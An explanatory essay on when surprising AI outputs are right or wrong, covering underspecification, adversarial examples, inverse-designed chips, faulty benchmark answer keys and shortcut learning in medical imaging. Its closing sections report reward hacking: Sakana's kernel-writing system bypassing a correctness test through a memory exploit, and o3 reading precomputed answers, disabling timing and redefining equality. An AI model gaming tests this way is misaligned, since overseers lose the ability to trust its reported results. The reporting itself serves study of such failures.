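Both fit the early weeks equally well. But in the first epidemic each person initially infects three others (0.3 × 10), and the standard equations give a peak at which about 30 per cent of the population is infectious. In the second, each person initially infects 1.4 others and the peak is about 4.5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D that training happened to start from.

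They then looked for the same effect in full-sized networks by training 50 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary held-out photographs, the networks averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so anyone choosing between them by this usual test would have regarded them as interchangeable.

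The researchers next gave the networks heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. Average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times what it had been. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The team also found that the performance of ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetic patients varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

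The variation matters most in these results. If a cue in the training data is so useful that training always favours it, retrained networks should all fail in the same way. Pomerleau suspected that the grass beside the highway was a cue of roughly this kind. When identically trained networks fail differently, the difference comes from chance rather than the data. Retraining with several seeds can therefore reveal errors but can't rule them out. If two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may share a shortcut.

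A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing AlphaFold 2's next prediction of a protein's shape because so many earlier ones proved accurate. That seems right for proteins like those already tested. But the 50 classifiers had nearly identical records, and those records did not show which would do best when the pictures changed.

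Medical imaging papers often report that a new method beats an old one by about one percentage point. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) used simulations to test such claims, assuming that a method's score varies by about one point between random seeds. They concluded that only differences of more than three points would justify confidence that the new method was better. They estimated the variation from datasets of a few hundred cases, so the threshold may be lower for larger datasets.

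Another response is to train many networks and keep the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether networks that score well on one test set also score well on another. The scores measure certified robustness, roughly the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change will alter the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between scores on the two sets was at least 96.6 per cent. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, it was as low as 31.1 per cent, so a network that scored best on the first set could easily be mediocre on the second.

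### When every answer agrees

A request for code can be underspecified. Several research tools detect ambiguity or mistakes by assuming that a language model will write different programs when given the same ambiguous request repeatedly. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption on three models by sampling up to ten programs per task and comparing how they behaved.

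All ten programs behaved alike and were wrong on at least 10 per cent of the tasks in MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. On versions of the exercises with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the figure was between 23 and 55 per cent. Without an oracle, nobody could tell these programs from ten matching correct ones. A tool that prompts the user for clarification only when the programs differ would therefore miss these errors.

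One of their examples could also count as a mistake in the tests. The task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests required the largest whole number. The researchers scored this as a failure because they treated the tests as defining what the developer wanted. Yet the description had not excluded decimals, and a programmer who read it the same way could reasonably object to the tests. Some of the failures they counted may therefore be reasonable answers to badly written task descriptions.

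### The dispute over adversarial examples

In the cases so far, one can tell, at least in principle, which outputs are errors. The argument over adversarial examples is about whether the rule the network used is an error too. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change invisible to people. A common early explanation was that networks had memorised noise, accidental quirks of their training pictures that don't help classify other pictures.

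Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were using patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled so that its average is zero:

- a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other
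- a useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to every picture.

A useful but non-robust feature helps the network on ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make that feature lead to a wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

To test the idea, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained network would put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the picture to match. In one version of this new training set, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat", and every picture looked mislabelled to a person. The team trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones with their correct labels.

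The new network classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent after normal training. If it had learned what people see, it would have called dogs cats and done worse than guessing. When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, accuracy was 63.3 per cent. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about ordinary pictures. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use such patterns.

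The altered picture still shows a panda, so the network got it wrong by any specification its developers would accept. But the experiment makes it harder to call the rule behind the answer a malfunction, because the same kind of rule helps the network classify unaltered pictures. Whether the rule is a shortcut or an unexpected valid solution depends partly on whether the specification covers deliberately altered pictures.

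*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the experiment tested usefulness in only one setting, training on labelled pictures. The paper counts a feature as useful only if networks can also learn from it in other ways, and denies that these patterns qualify.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that the patterns predict the label, but not that this makes them real properties of the things in the pictures. He adds a third category, the artefact, to signal and noise. An artefact is a product of the way an instrument or method processes its input. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was coming from, although there was no such streak in the scene. Buckner also gives an example from his time working in Germany, when sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest brought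 on a visual migraine whenever he cycled there. The migraine predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

Buckner leaves room for keeping some patterns that scientists cannot see. Some birds perceive colours in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people, and those colours may determine whether a mating display succeeds. A network might likewise detect something real that people cannot. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flare is normally a flaw, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted it in his *Star Trek* films.

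He suggests three ways to investigate:

- trace a pattern to the design choice that produces it, as engineers did with the checkerboard marks in early AI-generated pictures
- look for the same pattern with quite different methods, on the principle that an artefact of one method should not turn up in the others
- intervene on the pattern and see whether the world changes. Treating a migraine does nothing to a forest, but if scientists could make a protein fold differently by acting on a pattern that a network had found, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was real.

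These suggestions are sensible but hard to carry out. Buckner himself points out that comparing methods works poorly until researchers know which design choices produce which artefacts, because before then they don't know what to vary.

More recent work looks for the cause in superposition, the overlapping storage of features that makes neurons hard to read. If two features share neurons, a small push on one also disturbs the other, and an attacker can combine many such pushes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis proposed superposition as the rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), but the two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), small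 networks trained to resist attacks represented fewer features, so there was less overlap. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were robust, the networks dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### What an imperfect check lets through

Buckner recommends investigating every surprising result, but few people can do that. Most are more likely to run a quick check and look closely only at the results that pass. How useful the check is depends on what share of surprising results are valid.

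Suppose a system produces 1,000 surprising results, of which 50 are valid and 950 are errors. A check catches 90 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejects 30 per cent of the valid results. It therefore passes 95 errors (10 per cent of 950) and 35 valid results (70 per cent of 50), and discards the other 15 valid results. Only about 27 per cent of the 130 results that pass are valid.

The same calculation in terms of odds shows how the three figures combine:

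odds that a passed result is valid = (valid ÷ errors at the start) × (share of valid results passed ÷ share of errors passed)

Here that is (50 ÷ 950) × (0.7 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.37, the same as 35 to 95. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change | Valid results passed | Errors passed | Share of passed results that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| The check never rejects a valid result | 50 | 95 | 34% |
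| The check catches 98% of errors | 35 | 19 | 65% |
| 200 of the 1,000 results are valid | 140 | 80 | 64% |

Whether people can trust the results that pass a check depends most on the share of errors it catches. Raising that share from 90 to 98 per cent helps far more than eliminating wrong rejections altogether. Starting with more valid results helps about as much as that increase, but improving the check doesn't make more of the results valid. In practice, people seldom know how many of their surprising results are valid, because finding out would require the oracle they lack.

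A scientist hoping for a discovery may care more about the 15 good results that the check rejected, but more than 98 per cent of the 870 rejected results are errors.

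## When have unexpected outputs turned out to be right?

Some surprising results are easier to check than pump 14's alarm because they are designs that someone can build and measure. Engineers came to trust some unusual wireless chips this way before anyone could explain how their layouts worked.

### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reported in *Nature Communications* that they had used deep learning to design parts of wireless chips. These parts are flat metal structures, such as antennas, filters and power splitters, that steer high-frequency signals around a chip. Engineers usually make them from a few shapes whose behaviour they know from textbooks. The new structures look more like QR codes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can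 work better," Sengupta said in *The Engineer*.

A conventional designer picks a shape and adjusts it until it behaves as required. The team used inverse design, which starts from the required behaviour and searches for a shape. They divided the metal layer into a grid of squares, each filled with metal or left blank. A structure half a millimetre across had 25 by 25 squares, which allows 2⁶²⁵ arrangements, or about 10¹⁸⁸, far too many to test them all. Even a guided search has to test thousands of candidates, and accurately simulating the electromagnetic fields of each one is slow.

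The team therefore trained a network to stand in for the simulator. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes the steps:

1. The researchers used conventional software to work out how a large set of example grids would behave. For each grid they recorded its scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection bounces back and how much comes out at the others.
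2. They trained a convolutional neural network, a type often used for pictures, to predict these parameters from the grid.
3. They generated 4,000 grids at random, used the network to predict how each would behave, and selected those closest to the target. Random changes to the selected grids gave a new pool of 4,000, and the process was repeated.
4. They fabricated some of the resulting designs and measured them.

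The network in this process only makes predictions, while the search proposes the shapes. The finished structure is patterned metal with no network in it, so anyone who doubts the design can measure the metal without understanding the network's weights or the shape. The fabricated chips performed much as the network had predicted. The method produced a structure 300 micrometres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

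One of the fabricated circuits was a broadband amplifier containing asymmetrical structures with three connections, according to James (2025), in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*. Two earlier papers from the group also describe broadband amplifiers. The one in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Its maximum output was between about 47 and 89 milliwatts, depending on the frequency, and its efficiency was between 16 and 24.7 per cent. The one in *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) covered 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz and used three-connection splitters and combiners that the search had found.

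Other engineers took the work seriously early on. According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, Karahan and his fellow student Zheng Liu won the top award for it at a 2022 microwave symposium, and a public-private consortium later gave a team led by Sengupta a grant of nearly $10 million.

Sengupta also warned that the method has "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". The Engineer explains that it can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the designs did not work. Neither article gives a failure rate. The good measurements come from designs that the team chose to fabricate, so they are not evidence that a typical output of the search works.

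### Explanations that came later

Sengupta's remark that people cannot understand the designs may prove too pessimistic. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, used a similar method to design a filter meant to pass low frequencies and block high ones, on a grid of 13 by 13 squares a little over a centimetre across. The built filter passed more than 90 per cent of the signal's power at frequencies up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1 per cent above 9.5 gigahertz.

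They then measured the electric field above the metal, using a small crystal that changes the polarisation of laser light when a field acts on it. At frequencies that the filter lets through, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, although some squares on the path touched only at their corners. Isolated squares, separated from the path by a gap one square wide, probably slow the wave by interacting electrically with the path, though they might look like leftovers from the search. Near the cut-off frequency, standing waves formed, and above it the energy stayed close to the input.

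Zhou and colleagues compare this with coupled transmission lines, a standard type of filter, but say that the two correspond only "somewhat", which makes their explanation partial. It came after they had built the filter and found that it worked, so nobody needed it to accept the design. An engineer would have more need of an explanation if the filter had failed.

Sengupta returned to the failures with his student Jonathan Zhou in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026). They write that engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong when a search misses its target or a fabricated part behaves differently from the simulation. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, seven designs that had failed their specifications. The model received each layout as rows of text characters and could not use a calculator or write code.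 It could change at most twelve squares and was allowed five simulations of its changes.

All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one, the model identified a large block of metal that was connected only to the ground. It changed two squares to cut the block off from the ground and join it to the signal path, where it could store charge. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 to 0.42 decibels. In simulation, the loss fell to 0.456 decibels, or about 10 per cent of the signal's power instead of 17.

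The accurate prediction suggests that the model had understood something about this layout, but its understanding was patchy. In a separate test, it traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts but identified the frequency of only three of the eight designs that a search had produced for a particular frequency. The researchers also did not test whether random changes to twelve squares, with the same five simulations, would have repaired as many designs. The repaired designs exist only in simulation, so the evidence that they work is weaker than it is for the chips that Sengupta's group fabricated.

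### Detectors too big to try out

Gravitational-wave detectors pick up tiny ripples in space by comparing laser beams that have travelled along arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Mario Krenn and colleagues used a computer to search for better arrangements of the optical parts. According to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more"), the AI found a better detector design, but nobody understands why it works.

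Here "works" means that a simulation predicts greater sensitivity. Nobody has yet confirmed the prediction by measurement, and nobody can build a handful of these detectors to test it. The simulation is still serious evidence, because physicists understand the optics well and a sceptic could repeat the calculation with other software, as the cosmologists did with CLASS and CAMB. But a simulation includes only the kinds of noise that its programmers thought of. If they left one out, a search through many designs will tend to favour those that look better because of the omission.

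### Move 37

The best-known example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in its March 2016 match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game was so unlike what a professional would play that commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one, and the move became famous as an example of machine creativity.

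Winning the game was limited evidence that the move was good, because a strong player can win despite a bad move. The rules of Go determine who wins, but not how good each move is. To judge a single move, someone has to compare it with the alternatives, which in practice means playing out many continuations or asking a stronger player. Once a program is stronger than every person, the best available check may be another program of the same kind, which could make the same mistakes.

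Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether people could learn from AlphaZero, a later program that had mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. They developed a method for extracting concepts that appeared to go beyond what chess players already knew, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four became better at solving others like them.

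The grandmasters' improvement suggests that AlphaZero's unusual choices followed a pattern that people could grasp. If the choices had been accidents of training, the grandmasters would have learned nothing from them that carried over from one position to another. But the study had only four players, and solving positions that illustrate a concept does not show that a player will win more games with it. The study also came seven years after move 37, and the researchers were explaining different moves in a different game.

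### When the experts' answer was wrong

In all these cases, people doubted or failed to understand an output, but they had no wrong answer of their own to compare it with. The last of the five explanations for pump 14's alarm, a mistake in the test or reference answer, is harder to notice because a developer who sees a model's answer differ from an expert's will naturally assume the model is wrong.

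The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues made this assumption at first. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Raju had given an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected, so he set out to build a proper test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting set of 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many are variations on a published calculation. One asks for the four-dimensional version of a black hole problem that physicists had solved in five dimensions.

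OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and its own scripts, gave answers to several problems that differed from the reference answers, and the researchers marked these as errors. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answer was right in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Kagan-Kans reports an earlier score of nearly 90 per cent, so if the corrections account for the whole difference, they affected four or five problems.

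The problems were unpublished so that no model could have memorised the answers, but this also meant that few people had checked them. Another physicist who uses a published result may notice a mistake in it, whereas a mistake in private notes may remain until somebody repeats the work, as Astra did here. The experts had nothing like a machine-checked proof to rely on, so they had to redo the calculation and find the faulty step.

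The researchers rechecked these problems because Astra's answers differed from the experts'. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look. The corrected score is surely closer to the truth than the first one, but this kind of checking is better at finding correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right.

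*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists, most of them at Yale University, examined six widely used collections of physics questions on which AI models had scored surprisingly badly. Some of the grading mistakes were trivial. One question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight, P, resting on top. One model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Both equal about 0.136P, and multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 gives the second. The grading program gave the model no marks because it compared how the two expressions were written.

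In the three collections based on existing exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only 4 of the 152 apparent errors they examined to the model. The rest were mistakes by the grading program or faults in the questions and reference answers. However, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. A strong model's repeated failures are more likely than most to be caused by a faulty question, so these figures don't show that models are right 97 per cent of the time when a grader marks them wrong.

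They then repaired or removed the faulty questions, changed the grading and tested the models again. GPT-5.6-Sol's scores changed as follows:

| Collection | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
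| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench, the model went from about 27 right answers out of 100 to about 78 out of 87, so most of the gain came from recognising right answers that the old grader had rejected. On HLE-Physics, it went from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the score rose because there were fewer questions. Removing a question with no definite answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model's answer was right.

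### Tests that rejected working code

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, checks a model's code by running it. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer fixed. The model is given the report and the existing code and has to write its own fix, which counts as correct only if it passes tests that were withheld from the model.

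To make these tests fair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, three to a task, and kept the best 500. A year and a half later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

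About 35 per cent of the audited tasks had tests so narrow that they required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the model had to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it took account of type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests began by importing a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention. A correct fix without a function of that name would fail at the import, before any test of its behaviour ran.

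Another 19 per cent had tests that checked for things the description had not asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited, which were the ones its model had trouble with. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the full 500, which is still enough to distort comparisons between the best models. The highest score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so faulty tests could have caused many of the remaining failures.

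Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the project's release notes. A programmer who relied on the description alone would probably have failed. Passing a task like this may reflect what a model saw in training more than how well it can program.

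OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer collection of longer and more realistic tasks. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks identified as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review identified 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

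Some of these faults could make the models look better than they were. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests" as the main fault, meaning that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the collection, to score that high. The score does not show whether it guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix or passed with an incomplete one.

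### A circuit that worked on one chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that is hard to call either right or wrong. It had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He built it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections an engineer can rearrange by loading new settings. A computer generated settings at random, loaded each set into the chip, measured how well it separated the tones, and bred new settings from the best. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) reports that after thousands of generations the circuit could tell the tones apart, with no external components and no clock.

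The missing clock was surprising because telling two frequencies apart requires measuring time, which digital circuits normally do by counting clock ticks. The circuit also fit in a block of only 10 by 10 cells. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, called it "highly efficient" and attributed its efficiency to letting evolution explore beyond conventional design methods.

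When he looked for cells that the circuit could do without, he found some with no path to the main part of the circuit, which should not have affected the output. Yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values. They must have been affecting the other cells by some physical route that does not appear on a circuit diagram.

The circuit worked less well when Thompson loaded the same settings into a different part of the same chip. It was also reliable only within the range of temperatures at which it had evolved. Chip makers work hard to keep such differences from mattering, so that engineers can treat every cell as identical. But the search scored each circuit on only one patch of one chip, so the circuits it produced could rely on any quirk of that patch.

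Thompson's circuit was a valid solution by the specification he had given the search, and measurements confirmed this. A manufacturer would have called it defective, because customers expect a design to work on every copy of a chip and in a warm room. Thompson had not included that requirement in the score. The Princeton search was less prone to this particular problem because it scored designs with a network trained on simulations, which don't include the quirks of individual chips. It could instead have exploited errors in the network's predictions, and fabricating the designs was a way to check whether it had.

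To get a more dependable version of Thompson's circuit, an engineer could score every candidate on several chips at several temperatures, much as Pomerleau varied his pictures so that grass was no longer a reliable guide. The resulting circuit might well be larger or slower to evolve, because it could not rely on the local quirks that made the original so small.

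## When have apparent successes turned out to be errors?

Thompson found the limits of his circuit by loading it into another part of the chip. In 2018 a team of doctors and engineers similarly tested a pneumonia detector on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of its training images, and it did noticeably worse.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, and held out a fifth of the patients from both for testing.

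They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with signs of pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on the held-out X-rays but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The same network scored higher on the mixture of X-rays from both hospitals than on held-out X-rays from either one alone, where it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It did better on the mixture because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from NIH, so the source of an X-ray was a strong clue to whether it showed the disease.

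One can work out how much. Take a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the others came from NIH. If someone picks one X-ray with pneumonia and one without:

- in about 73 per cent of pairs (0.91 × 0.80), the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly
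- in about 25 per cent, both are from the same hospital, so the rule can only guess and is right half the time
- in the remaining 2 per cent, the hospitals are the other way round and the rule is wrong.

The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried such a rule on the test X-rays. The rule uses no information from the lungs, yet its AUC is not far below the network's 0.931.

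The researchers trained a network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token was not essential, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

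So the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a shortcut, a cue that works on the training and test data but fails elsewhere. To find out whether networks really do this, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5 per cent of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how the cases were split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
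|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who chose between these five networks by the usual held-out test would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

The shortcut also worked on the held-out test X-rays, because they came from the same two hospitals, with the same difference in pneumonia rates. The test was sound by ordinary standards, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test sets. Training and testing at a single hospital might not help either. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart without a mistake. Although one manufacturer's files had light and dark reversed, the researchers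 noticed the differences only when they looked through the X-rays by hand.

The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The true AUC could plausibly have been from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at only one of the other two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. The experiment with the five sets is better evidence for the shortcut, because the researchers controlled how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia.

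### The same shortcut in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many researchers built systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to see what it had learned. Like several published systems, theirs took all its positive X-rays from one collection and all its negative ones from another. The 408 positives came from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives came from NIH. The system could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to tell positives from negatives.

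*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published papers took their negative images from a database of children aged one to five, so a network could do well by telling adults from small children.

DeGrave and colleagues' network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. They tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but neither closed the gap. To find out which cues mattered, they swapped the left-or-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and its odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect.

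Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. For example, the patient's position in the picture differed between positive and negative X-rays in both sets of data, so part of the performance that remained in Valencia may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the network's total performance, including the half it had lost. The X-rays did, however, contain real signs that a network could learn. When the team trained another network to make negative pictures look positive, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, though it also altered the markers.

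A later review by Roberts and colleagues, cited in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, found that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it covered was of potential clinical use. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers tried to remove the known giveaways by dropping the children's X-rays and cropping every picture to the lungs. But their networks could still use differences between the sources, and the researchers could only guess what those differences were.

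Researchers have also built tools to look for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell a dataset's positive pictures from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes may still contain shortcuts based on properties that nobody tested.

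More recently, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason for the shortage of usable models and says that more data does not necessarily help. Its free software, AutoQC, flags suspect images for human review before training.

### Fast programs that did no work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip, and improved them with an evolutionary search. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine learning library.

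Some of the kernels were bogus. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of them and noticed that the system had bypassed the correctness test. Sakana confirmed this in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the test "in a number of cases", and had found other loopholes too. The company apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise its results.

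The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab maintains KernelBench, the collection of tasks that Sakana used. Its *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass. Suppose the testing program first runs the standard version, which leaves the right answer, say the numbers 3 and 7, in the chip's memory. The new kernel then gets the same memory for its own output. If it writes nothing there, the testing program reads 3 and 7, which match the right answer, and passes the kernel.

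Both measurements were accurate, in that the numbers in memory matched the right answer and the kernel was very fast. An evolutionary search that rewards speed will favour a kernel like this over any that does the computation, because doing the computation takes longer. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

A rough calculation might have exposed the problem earlier. A chip needs a minimum time to read a kernel's inputs, so a kernel that finishes sooner cannot have read them all. The revised KernelBench includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speed is plausible. Another precaution is to measure the real goal separately from the score that guides the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this by evaluating the agents' code on real tasks withheld from the agents.

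### METR's June 2025 report

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found similar behaviour in models from several companies. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the running test for the right answer, already computed by the scoring code, and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scoring code used to measure the time. In another case, o3 redefined equality so that its output would match anything.

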